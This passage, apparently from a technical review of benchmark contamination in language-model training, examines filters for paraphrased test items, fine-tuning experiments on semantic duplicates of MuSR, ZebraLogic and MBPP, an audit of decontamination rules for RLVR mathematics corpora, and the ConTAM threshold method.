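| LLM Decontaminator | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The zeros for 10-grams arose partly because the rewording procedure rejected any version that the detector could still match. They show that a paraphrase can get past an n-gram filter, but not how often ordinary paraphrases do.

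The embedding filters failed less predictably. General text embeddings almost never matched a Chinese translation to its English original. The multilingual model handled translations well but scored only 0.111 on US history questions reworded in English. A threshold that worked for one subject also failed for another. A threshold of 0.8 separated duplicates from other abstract algebra questions but often missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

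The LLM Decontaminator scored high because its test was easy. Duplicates made up half of the sample, and random pairs are simple to reject. The tool's recall was far lower on the more varied pairs that Di and colleagues labelled.

### Reworded, original and new questions

A common check for contamination compares a model's score on the original test with its score on a reworded version. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this check on 74 models that another group had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B. The group had deliberately trained each model on one of four benchmarks (ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU), using reworded test questions for eight of the models.

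The check flagged none of the eight models. It looks for higher scores on the original questions than on the reworded ones, but relative to the model before fine-tuning, the eight models scored 9 points lower on the originals. Xiao and Cheng detected them with a third set, made up of new, unpublished questions of the same kind, on which the eight models scored 33 points lower than on the reworded ones. Two models trained only on a benchmark's ordinary training questions showed almost no gap in either comparison.

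If the researchers corrected both gaps in the same way, subtracting one from the other shows that the models scored about 24 points higher on the original questions than on new ones, although they had never trained on the original wording. Roughly three quarters of the advantage on reworded questions therefore carried over to the originals. Whether training also raised scores on the new questions cannot be determined from these gaps.

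*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that training on paraphrased test questions also raised models' scores on the original benchmark when the questions were about images. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question, and the researchers kept the one that shared the fewest 5-grams with the original.

### Duplicating half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues made semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the duplicates, and tested it on both halves. Any gain on the held-out half could not come from recalling those items from the added data. They also used a control benchmark to check whether the gain carried over to a different test of a similar ability.

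They made the duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories with two suspects, which a language model writes from a tree of facts and deductions. For the closest duplicates, the researchers generated a new story from the same tree. For the others, they first changed one branch of the tree, or every branch about the innocent suspect, without changing the answer or the reasoning it required.
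- For ZebraLogic's puzzles, they paraphrased the text, shuffled the clues, or substituted new categories (shapes for colours, for instance), alone or in combination.
- For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five paraphrases of each task and five different Python solutions with a comment above every line. The researchers ran these solutions against the benchmark's own tests.

For comparison, they also trained on exact copies of the same half, and on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's training data with the highest embedding similarity to the benchmark. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training lasted 6 epochs for MuSR and 10 for the other two.

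| Benchmark and training data | Duplicated half | Held-out half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: True Detective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same tree | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| One branch changed | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| All of the innocent suspect's branches changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
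| Similar texts, supervised data | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| Similar texts, reinforcement-learning data | – | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Shuffled and substituted | 36.0% | 36.8% | 50.7% |
| Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0% | 36.0% | 49.4% |
| All three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
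| Similar texts, supervised data | – | 22.9% | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Paraphrased, with new solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, supervised data | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The halves contain 125 MuSR stories, 500 ZebraLogic puzzles and about 210 MBPP tasks. By the formula that the researchers give, the standard error of a score on one half is about 3 points for MuSR, 2 for ZebraLogic and 3.4 for MBPP. (The smaller errors they report for MuSR and ZebraLogic seem to assume the size of the whole benchmark.)

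### MuSR: the same gain on both halves

Training on either semantic duplicates or exact copies of 125 MuSR murder mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on those mysteries and on the other 125. The two halves differed by at most 0.6 points in every MuSR run, so the model hardly benefited from having seen a particular story.

Olmo 3 must have learned something that applies to all the stories. Each one has two suspects and the same kinds of facts (means, motive, opportunity and suspicious details), so a model can learn what to look for. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger "teacher" model, and Olmo 3's score depended on which teacher was used. In a separate set of shorter runs, it reached 86% to 87% with reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, which itself scores 91.6% on MuSR, and 81% to 83% with reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. In both cases it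 scored a little below its teacher, as one would expect if it had learned the teacher's way of working through such a story.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The MuSR results support the first claim well. The evidence for the second is a flat score on True Detective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scores near chance. A model could become noticeably better at solving mysteries and still fail these puzzles, so the flat score is only weak evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks, as the researchers acknowledge.

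It is also unclear whether the gain required duplicates. The comparison with similar texts was meant to settle this, but the training data contained nothing much like MuSR, so the run shows only that loosely related text does not help. A better comparison would be a model trained on new mysteries that the same generator built from different trees, with the same kind of worked reasoning. If these also raised accuracy to 86%, the gain would come from practice at the task, and removing duplicates of test items would not prevent it. Spiesberger and colleagues generated 250 new mysteries but used them as an extra test set, and no run in the table trained on them.

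### ZebraLogic: the wording mattered

The results on ZebraLogic were nearly the opposite. Fine-tuning on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the duplicated half and 6.5 on the held-out half. Fine-tuning on paraphrases changed it by +2.3 and −0.7 points, which is within the noise, even though the paraphrases kept every name and value and the logic of every clue. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves.

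The researchers tentatively suggest that each change moved the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning about them further from the test, until training on them did more harm than good. That fits the earlier results on format, such as the ten-point loss when Gu and colleagues wrote CRUXEval's assertions the other way round. It also means that missing a semantic duplicate does very little harm for ZebraLogic.

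These results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic during reinforcement learning, so many of the "held-out" puzzles were not new to it. Exact copies in the added data may have helped partly by making it easier for the model to recall puzzles it had already seen. The control benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions and does not closely test the skill these puzzles require.

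### MBPP: recall from copies, learning from variants

On MBPP, fine-tuning on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the duplicated half but only 2.4 points on the held-out half, because the model had mostly memorised answers. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised accuracy less on the duplicated half (8.7 points) but more on the held-out half (7.2 points).

They also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which is about 19 more of its 164 problems and a larger gain than on MBPP. With exact copies, the HumanEval score fell to 49.2%. Some tasks in the two benchmarks may overlap, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because exact copies should then have helped on HumanEval too.

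The model may simply have become better at Python. For each task, it trained on several solutions by Opus, a much stronger model, each with a different approach and an explanation of every line. The exact copies had only the benchmark's own solution, so the comparison changes the quality and variety of the training data along with the wording. To find out whether it mattered that the tasks came from MBPP, the researchers would have needed a run on commented Opus solutions to other beginners' exercises.

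The sample is also small. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors on the held-out half of MBPP and about 2.2 on HumanEval. Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates raised the MBPP score by 2.4 points, compared with 7.2 for semantic duplicates, a difference of only about one standard error. The claim that duplicates help on MBPP and merely similar exercises do not is therefore plausible but far from certain.

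### A smaller dose in ordinary data

In the runs described so far, the model trained only on duplicates, which no developer would do by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data. They based the proportion of duplicates on their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem.

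The clean training set had 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, none of which duplicated MuSR. For the contaminated set, the researchers replaced 500 of these examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 stories in one half of MuSR. Each story had four duplicates among the 10,000 examples, but the duplicates of all 125 stories together made up 5% of the data. A third set contained four exact copies of each story instead.

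They fine-tuned the base versions of three models on each set for ten epochs, with settings close to the official Olmo 3 recipe, and sampled 20 answers per question. The table shows the percentage-point difference from the clean run at the same epoch.

| Model | Epoch | Semantic duplicates, duplicated half | Semantic duplicates, held-out half | Exact copies, duplicated half | Exact copies, held-out half |
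|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 | +1.8 | −0.9 | +14.8 | −1.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10 | +16.9 | +11.4 | +23.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | −0.1 | +5.2 | +12.4 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | +13.2 | +9.9 | +38.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | +15.0 | +12.6 | +44.1 | +17.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10 | +15.3 | +11.4 | +37.7 | +11.7 |

At epoch 10, semantic duplicates had raised accuracy on the held-out half by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each increase was statistically significant.

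The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. Halfway through training, at epoch 5, the contaminated run had no lead on the held-out half. It then rose from 56.5% to 62.4%, while the clean run fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. More than half of the final gap comes from the clean run getting worse, and the contaminated run finished 5 points above the clean run's epoch 5 score. The p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Qwen3.5 result is much stronger evidence, because the contaminated run already led by 12.6 points at epoch 5 and the clean run kept improving.

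The models trained for ten epochs, while developers often go through a general fine-tuning set only two or three times. With four duplicates per story, the models saw some version of each duplicated story 40 times. But real fine-tuning sets are also far larger than the 10,000 examples used here. The experiment matches the estimated rate of duplicates, and at that rate Olmo 3's 2 million supervised prompts would contain 800 duplicates of each item. A single pass would then expose the model to versions of each item 800 times, compared with 40 in this experiment.

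A bigger problem is that the five percent share of duplicates comes from a different benchmark, MBPP. MBPP's tasks are common exercises that thousands of people have written up independently, whereas nobody would write a murder mystery to MuSR's plan by accident, and the audit found none in Olmo 3's data. MBPP's natural duplicates also include code in other languages and some wrong answers, while the MuSR duplicates were generated with the benchmark's own procedure and templates. Training on five percent of such material is closer to the CRUXEval experiments, where training data and test shared a generator, than to accidental contamination. The 10 to 11 points therefore measure that mixture's effect on MuSR and are only a guess at how much natural duplicates have raised MBPP scores.

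True Detective is again a weak control for Olmo 3, which stayed near chance on it. The contaminated Qwen3 run improved modestly on True Detective, so some of that model's gain may have carried over to other mysteries.

### What the gains mean for a filter

The MuSR results give another reason to distrust the method Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, which sorts test items into clean and dirty ones and compares the scores. LoRA training on MuSR duplicates raised Olmo 3's scores on both halves by about 20 points, and even a perfect sort would have shown a difference of less than one point between them. Reporting only the clean half would not have corrected the score either. Developers who want to avoid this kind of inflation have to remove the duplicates before training or test the model on a different kind of benchmark.

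The gain on the duplicated half can be split in two:

gain on duplicated items = gain on held-out items + gain from having seen those particular items

The split assumes that the two halves respond equally to practice, which seems reasonable for MuSR. In the mixed-data runs at epoch 10, semantic duplicates added only 5.5 points for the particular items in Olmo 3, 3.3 in Qwen3 and 3.9 in Qwen3.5. Exact copies added 22.8, 32.2 and 26.0 points, respectively. Both Qwen models had practically memorised the copied stories, scoring 99% and 100%.

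So a filter that catches only near-verbatim copies still prevents the largest distortion. The duplicates it misses mostly contribute a gain that all items share, which is hard for any overlap filter to remove because new mysteries that match no test item might also produce it. A filter that finds duplicates for only some items may leave more inflation than its catch rate suggests, since the remaining duplicates can raise the score on every item. Spiesberger and colleagues did not vary the share of duplicated items, so it is unknown how quickly the gain shrinks as a filter catches more.

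These figures apply to fine-tuning, and contamination earlier in training can behave differently. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports on models of up to 344 million parameters, pre-trained on web text with added copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies because the models memorised the test set, not because they improved at mathematics, much as happened with the exact copies of MBPP. Later training can also erase the effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that models could forget test items they had seen as many as 144 times if the training data exceeded five times the amount that the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for a model's size, as it does for many modern models. Fine-tuning comes near the end of training, when much less data follows to make the model forget a leaked item, so a missed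 duplicate probably matters more there.

MBPP raises the opposite concern, that a filter can remove useful data. A strict semantic filter would have discarded all the paraphrased exercises, and with them most or all of the gain on HumanEval. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report, next to each target benchmark, a control benchmark from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance. HumanEval met that condition here, and the gain on it is the only reason to think that the MBPP duplicates taught the model more than how to pass MBPP.

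## Reinforcement learning data: what a strict filter removes by mistake

The reworded MBPP exercises came from an experiment, so they do not show how often filters discard clean examples from real training sets. Measuring that requires reading what the filters remove. In October 2026, Xin reviewed a sample of removed mathematics problems from reinforcement learning data, where many problems are variations on the same templates. Most of the problems the strictest filter removed in that sample were not contaminated.

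### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks the model's solutions. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the verifier as giving each solution a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics, the verifier can compare the final answer with a known one, and for code it can run tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) credits the method to the team behind Tulu 3.

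GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt gets +0.75 and a failing one −0.25, before scaling. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the problem provides no training signal. The model is given no written solution, only a reward based on whether its own answer was right. A leaked problem therefore probably gives the model less information in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning.

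Developers usually build RLVR datasets by filtering, rewriting and recombining older ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources. Five of these sources are synthetic and supply 31% of the problems, including 83,407 in the style of the AMC, an American high-school contest. These synthetic problems can easily resemble test problems without being copies of them.

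### Sixteen corpora and eight rules

Xin audited sixteen open corpora of mathematics problems, most of them released between late 2024 and late 2025. They include DeepScaleR, DAPO-Math-17k, Big-Math and OpenR1-Math. Two others are controls and, judging by their names, consist of the ordinary training problems for GSM8K and MATH. Together the corpora hold 1,673,514 training items, with a problem that appears in two corpora counted twice, and 1,197,691 different problem texts.

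Xin compared these items with 1,949 test problems from six benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 problems), MATH-500 (500), the 2023 AMC (40), and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME (30 each), a harder contest. The 2026 AIME came out after developers had built most of the corpora, so those corpora should contain few true copies of it.

An existing pipeline searched for exact matches, shared n-grams and embedding similarity, and produced 21,796 candidate pairs of a training item and a test problem. Xin then evaluated eight rules for deciding which training items to remove:

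- The exact rule removes an item if its text matches a test problem exactly or almost exactly, after cleaning up spacing, capitals and mathematical notation.
- The lexical rule also removes an item at 50% overlap in 13-grams, or at an estimated Jaccard similarity of 0.7. (Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either.)
- Five similarity rules remove everything the lexical rule does, plus any item with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.98.
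- The judge rule removes exact matches and any item that a language model has judged to be the same problem as a test problem or to contain it. For pairs that the model had not judged, it requires very high n-gram overlap, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 together with the same final answer.

### How the reviewers checked the removals

Xin grouped the candidate pairs by corpus, benchmark, similarity and the rules that flagged them, then drew up to two pairs from each group. Two reviewers read the resulting sample of 594 pairs. In the results, each pair counts in proportion to the size of its group, so a pair from a group of 100 counts much more than one from a group of three. This corrects for the uneven sampling, but it means a few reviewed pairs can strongly influence an estimate.

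The reviewers worked independently and saw neither the similarity scores nor the rules' decisions. They used six labels. Two were for contamination: the training and test problems were the same, perhaps in different words, or the training item revealed the solution to the test problem. Three were for pairs that were not contamination: the same scenario with different numbers or conditions, a related but different problem, and an unrelated problem. The sixth was for uncertain cases. The reviewers agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the other 63.

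Judging single pairs can exaggerate the number of mistaken removals, because a training item that resembles one test problem by accident may be a copy of another. Xin therefore drew a second sample of 80 training items, five from each corpus, and had the reviewers check every candidate match for each item, 83 pairs in all. An item counted as a confirmed false removal only if the reviewers judged none of its matches to be contamination or uncertain.

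### Removals and mistakes

The second and third columns of the table cover all 1,673,514 training items. The last three cover only the 80 sampled items.

| Rule | Removed from all items | Share of all items | Removed from sample | Confirmed false | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 82 | 0.005% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lexical | 1,021 | 0.061% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge | 1,314 | 0.079% | 6 | 0 | 1 |
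| Similarity 0.98 | 1,106 | 0.066% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity 0.95 | 1,491 | 0.089% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity 0.90 | 2,720 | 0.16% | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Similarity 0.85 | 7,701 | 0.46% | 25 | 19 | 1 |
| Similarity 0.80 | 16,067 | 0.96% | 59 | 52 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the similarity rule removed over twelve times as many items as the judge rule. In the sample, 52 of the similarity rule's 59 removals (88%) were confirmed mistakes.

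Xin repeatedly warns that the 88% applies to the sample, not to the 16,067 removals from the full data. The sample takes five items from every corpus regardless of its size, so it doesn't represent the whole collection. The other figures allow a rough estimate of the share for the full data, though Xin doesn't make one. On the reviewed pairs, the judge rule found at least 98% of the contamination, and at least 95% of the pairs it flagged with a clear label were contaminated. If those rates also hold for whole items, about 1,300 of the candidate items are contaminated, so more than 90% of the 16,067 removals were mistakes.

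At thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98, the filter wrongly removes the same single item from the sample, because each rule removes everything that the next looser one does. The false-removal rate rises from 20% at 0.95 to 25% at 0.98 only because the 0.95 rule also removed one unresolved item, which makes its rate one in five instead of one in four. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the looser filter is less accurate. The mistake comes from the lexical rule, which both similarity rules include, so raising the similarity threshold further could not have prevented it.

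The strictest setting removes little additional contamination. By similar subtraction, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 removed another 8,366 items from the full data and 34 from the sample. Of those 34, 33 were confirmed mistakes and one was unresolved. The larger sample of pairs contained a little contamination in this range. Huang and colleagues, however, found substantial leakage at similarities of about 0.80, particularly where multiple-choice questions had become open-ended. They used a different embedding model and more benchmarks, so their 0.80 may not correspond to Xin's.

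The judge rule made no confirmed mistakes, but it removed only six of the sampled items. Even if 39% of its removals were mistakes, a random six would include none about one time in twenty. The larger sample of pairs provides better evidence for this rule.

### Why no similarity threshold met the target

Before the review, Xin set a target of at least 90% precision, counting uncertain pairs as mistakes. The precision figures in the table leave uncertain pairs out instead. Xin split the pairs into a calibration set, for choosing a threshold, and a held-out set with different test problems and three corpora not in the calibration set.

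| Rule | Calibration precision | Calibration recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 9% | 100% | 7% |
| Lexical | 18% | 26% | 70% | 30% |
| Judge | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Similarity 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% |
| Similarity 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% |
| Similarity 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% |

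No similarity rule came close to the target on the calibration set, so Xin selected none of them. The judge rule would have failed the same test. With uncertain pairs counted as mistakes, its precision was 81% on the calibration set and 94% on the held-out set.

Each similarity rule also flags everything the lexical rule flags, so none of them could have met the target at any threshold. By Xin's weighted counts, the lexical rule wrongly flagged 285 calibration pairs, while the calibration set contained about 235 contaminated ones. A rule that found all 235 and added no false positives to the 285 would have a precision of 45%. Xin did not test a filter based only on embedding similarity, so the result does not show that one would fail.

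The evidence against relying on a fixed threshold is stronger. At a threshold of 0.95, the similarity rule flags some pairs that the lexical rule doesn't. By the weighted counts, about a third of these extra pairs were contaminated in the calibration set, compared with more than 95% in the held-out set. A threshold tuned on one group of corpora could therefore be badly wrong for the next. The judge rule performed much more consistently across the two sets.

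All these recall figures apply only to the candidate pairs, so a reworded or translated problem that the search missed does not count against any rule, including the judge rule. The audit also covers only mathematics in English.

### The same problem with different numbers

Xin's reviewers counted a problem with the same scenario but different numbers as clean, which is the most disputable of their labels. A contest problem quoted by Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, makes a good example. It asks for the area of the region defined by

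||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1

Yao and colleagues turn it into a template by replacing each 1 with a number a. The region is then four diamonds, each of area 2a², so the answer is 8a². Suppose a training item has a = 3 and answer 72, while the test problem has a = 1 and answer 8. A model that memorised "72" would get the test problem wrong, but one that learned to look for four diamonds would get it right.

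As with Kadane's algorithm, the argument for removing the training item is that the hard part is finding the method, here seeing the diamonds, and the test problem then requires only different arithmetic. Nvidia's filter for Nemotron follows this reasoning. Its judge has a label for training problems that use the same method as a test problem and differ only in surface details or numbers. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the pipeline counts these as contamination and removes them if the judge rates the unfair advantage at 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4.

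A variant can also reveal the test answer. Huang and colleagues found a training problem about a game in which a player combines powers of two on a row of nine cells. The task is to find the greatest possible number of moves if the final cell contains 2ⁿ, and the answer is a formula in n. The test problem adds a story about a genie and sets n to 40. Putting 40 into the formula gives the test answer, 200,293,447. A rule that kept every variant with changed numbers would keep this one, although a judge might flag it on the grounds that the general problem contains the specific one.

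One reason to keep variants is that most of them do not reveal the test answer. Another is that mathematics training should include practice in applying a known method to new numbers. Some benchmarks also require training on variants. *OMEGA* (2025) trains models on easier problems from a template and tests them on harder ones from the same template, to see whether they can extend a method. A filter that removed all template variants would remove all of its training data.

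Yao and colleagues seem to offer further support. They found that models that solve a problem often fail when its numbers change. They created up to five variants of each problem from the 2023 AMC. Light-R1-7B-DS, a model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 78.6% of the original problems but solved every variant for only 54.9% of them. If solving one version does not reliably carry over to others, as they conclude, training on a variant might not help much with the test problem either.

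However, requiring a model to solve every variant is a harsh standard. The same model answered 75.8% of the individual variants correctly, only about three points below its score on the originals. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved all five variants of a problem 25% of the time. The five models of this size that had been through reinforcement learning had average variant scores 2 to 11 points below their scores on the originals. Most of their ability carried over to new numbers, which if anything strengthens the case for removing variants. This evidence is indirect, though, because Yao and colleagues did not train models on variants.

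Spiesberger and colleagues trained on altered versions of MuSR stories. The gain was as large on held-out stories as on those whose variants were used in training, so practice with the template may matter more than similarity to a particular test problem.

A sensible rule for removing variants would depend on the benchmark. GSM8K problems use everyday arithmetic, and a model will have seen their methods many times, so removing variants with new numbers achieves little. An AIME problem often depends on one unusual idea, and the three editions in the audit have only 90 problems in total. Removing variants of those problems would protect much more of what the test measures and would probably discard few training items.

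The choice also affects how the rules in the audit compare. Xin's 52 confirmed mistakes include changed numbers, related problems and unrelated problems, but Xin doesn't state how many of each. If changed numbers counted as contamination, the rule at 0.80 would have made fewer mistakes. The judge rule would have missed more contamination, because it is designed to keep pairs that its language model labels as variants. Some of its high accuracy therefore comes from using the same definition as the reviewers. Xin released the labels, so others can recalculate the results under a stricter definition.

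### Why most removals can be wrong

A filter that rarely flags clean items can still remove mostly clean items if they far outnumber the duplicates. For example, in a hypothetical dataset of 1,000,000 items with 400 duplicates, a filter that catches 90% of the duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of the clean items would remove 360 duplicates and 9,996 clean items.

| | Duplicates | Clean items |
|---|---|---|
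| In the data | 400 | 999,600 |
| Removed | 360 | 9,996 |
| Kept | 40 | 989,604 |

The filter removes 10,356 items, of which 96.5% are clean. In general, if p is the share of duplicates in the data, r the share of duplicates that the filter catches, and f the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, then

share of removals that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With p at 0.04%, the term for clean items dominates unless f is tiny. For 90% of the removals to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 40 of the 999,600 clean items, or 0.004%. Raising a similarity threshold that far would usually let many duplicates through.

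A second check on the removed items solves much of this problem. Suppose a language model reviews the 10,356 items, confirming 95% of the duplicates and wrongly confirming 2% of the clean items. The filter then removes 342 duplicates and about 200 clean items, so 63% of its removals are correct. The model's error rate on clean items is twice that of the first filter, but duplicates make up 3.5% of the items it reviews, compared with 0.04% of the full dataset. The model also reviews only about 1% of the data. Production pipelines with a judge use the same arrangement.

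The base rate also helps explain the audit's results. Among pairs with a clear label, about 4% of the calibration set and 11% of the held-out set were contaminated. The similarity rule at 0.80 flagged nearly all the contaminated candidates but also most of the clean ones, so its precision, 5% on the calibration set and 16% on the held-out set, was not much better than picking candidates at random. The judge rule wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean candidates in each set.

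"False-removal rate" can mislead because it could mean either the share of removals that were mistakes or the share of clean data that the filter removed. In the invented example, those figures are 96.5% and 1%. In the audit, 88% of the sampled removals by the rule at 0.80 were mistakes, but the rule removed less than 1% of the full data, so it cannot have wrongly removed more than 1% of the clean items.

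### What the lost problems are worth

Xin did not train any models, so the audit measures how many clean items each rule removes but not how losing them affects a model. Even a filter with a very high false-removal rate may do almost no harm if a developer can easily replace the clean items it removes. In the invented example, the filter removes about 28 clean items for every duplicate. That loss is serious if each item is a contest problem that took an expert hours to write, but trivial if a program can generate 9,996 similar problems overnight.

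Replacements are often available. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a method that automatically turned ordinary web text into more than 700,000 RLVR tasks. Training on these tasks improved models that had stopped improving on existing data. However, the tasks are multiple-choice and may not fully replace open problems. When Huang and colleagues removed the multiple-choice format from two of their sources, a small model's average score rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

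Huang and colleagues also trained two sizes of Qwen3 with and without the leaked items, which were training problems that matched a benchmark. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Dataset | All items | Leaked items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | DeepScaleR | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DAPO-Math-17k | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | DeepScaleR | 24.4% | 26.1% |
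| Qwen3 8B | DAPO-Math-17k | 29.4% | 29.6% |

The average did not fall in any of the four comparisons, so the removed items were at least not essential. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from, and that removing them improves training, but the differences are too small to support this. The paper reports the 8B model's average after training on the decontaminated DAPO data as 29.6% in one place and 29.3% in another, so even repeated measurements can differ by more than the gain. The largest change, from 16.9% to 23.4% on the 2024 AIME, is two of its 30 problems. As with phi-1, no control run removed the same number of items at random.

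Another of their runs suggests that leaked problems may do little harm in RLVR. They trained the 1.7B model separately on each source, one of which was a set of 6,093 problems from benchmarks that included the 2023 AMC. Training on this set raised the model's score on that AMC from 28.2% to 42.7%, but training on Orca-Math, a set of synthetic problems, raised it to 42.8%. The benchmark problems gave no visible advantage, even though the run was long enough for about ten passes over them. This is a single run of a small model on a 40-problem test, and a larger model might memorise more. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues suspected that leaked ZebraLogic puzzles had raised Olmo 3's score during reinforcement learning.

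Huang and colleagues also tested replacement directly by removing the leaked items from DAPO and adding problems from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites that their tests had marked as learnable. The small model averaged 15.7% and the large one 29.6%, compared with 15.0% and 29.3% when they removed the leaked items without replacing them. These gains are again small, but there is no sign that removing the leaked items caused a loss that new problems could not make up.

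Replacement is harder when the filter removes a rare kind of problem. Xin found that even the rule at 0.80 hardly changed each corpus's share of the total, so no corpus lost much more than the others. Those shares cannot show whether the losses were concentrated in one topic. Similarity filters remove the problems closest to the benchmarks, so an overall loss of 1% could include most of the training problems of one unusual type. A developer can check for this by grouping the removed items by topic or template and comparing each group with the items that remain.

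## Choosing a threshold by its effect on scores

Xin's reviewers decided what counted as contamination by reading pairs of problems, while Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, used the model's scores. They assumed that a good overlap measure marks the test items on which a model gained from its training data. Their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), therefore compares measures, match lengths and thresholds by how far the score falls when the marked items are removed.

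### Estimated performance gain

The estimated performance gain (EPG) is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the part marked clean. A question's overlap is the share of its text that occurs in the training data. In an invented benchmark of 200 questions, a model answers 120 correctly (60%).

| Overlap | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% | 40 | 36 |
| above 20%, up to 50% | 40 | 30 |
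| above 0%, up to 20% | 60 | 27 |
| none | 60 | 27 |

At a threshold of 50%, 160 questions count as clean. The model answers 84 of them correctly (52.5%), so the EPG is 7.5 points. At a threshold of 20%, 120 questions count as clean. The model answers 54 of them correctly (45%), so the EPG is 15 points. By ConTAM's logic, the 50% threshold missed 40 questions that had helped the model.

Marking every question with any overlap also gives an EPG of 15 points, but leaves only 60 clean questions. To favor the threshold that marks fewer, Singh and colleagues divide the EPG by a standard error:

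z = EPG / (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark (0.49 in the example) and N is the number of clean items. The z-score is 1.9 at a threshold of 50%, 3.4 at 20% and 2.4 at zero, so ConTAM picks 20%.

The EPG also equals the share of items marked, multiplied by the difference between the scores on marked and clean items. At the 20% threshold, that is 0.4 × (82.5 − 45), or 15 points. Since the scores can differ by at most 100 points, a measure that marks 3% of a benchmark cannot give an EPG above 3 points, however much those items leaked.

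### Four ways to count a match

Singh and colleagues compared three existing overlap measures and a new one on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion), whose pre-training data they could search. The last column gives the number of model-benchmark pairs, out of 91, in which each measure, at its best threshold, found a statistically significant EPG.

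| Measure | Overlap score of a test item | Earlier use | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGRAM-MATCH | share of its n-grams found in the training data | PaLM | 37 |
| TOKEN-MATCH | share of its tokens that lie in such an n-gram | GPT-3 | 36 |
| TOKEN-EXTEND | the same, but a match may run on past a few differing tokens | Llama 2 | 33 |
| LONGEST-MATCH | share of its tokens in the single longest match | new | 54 |

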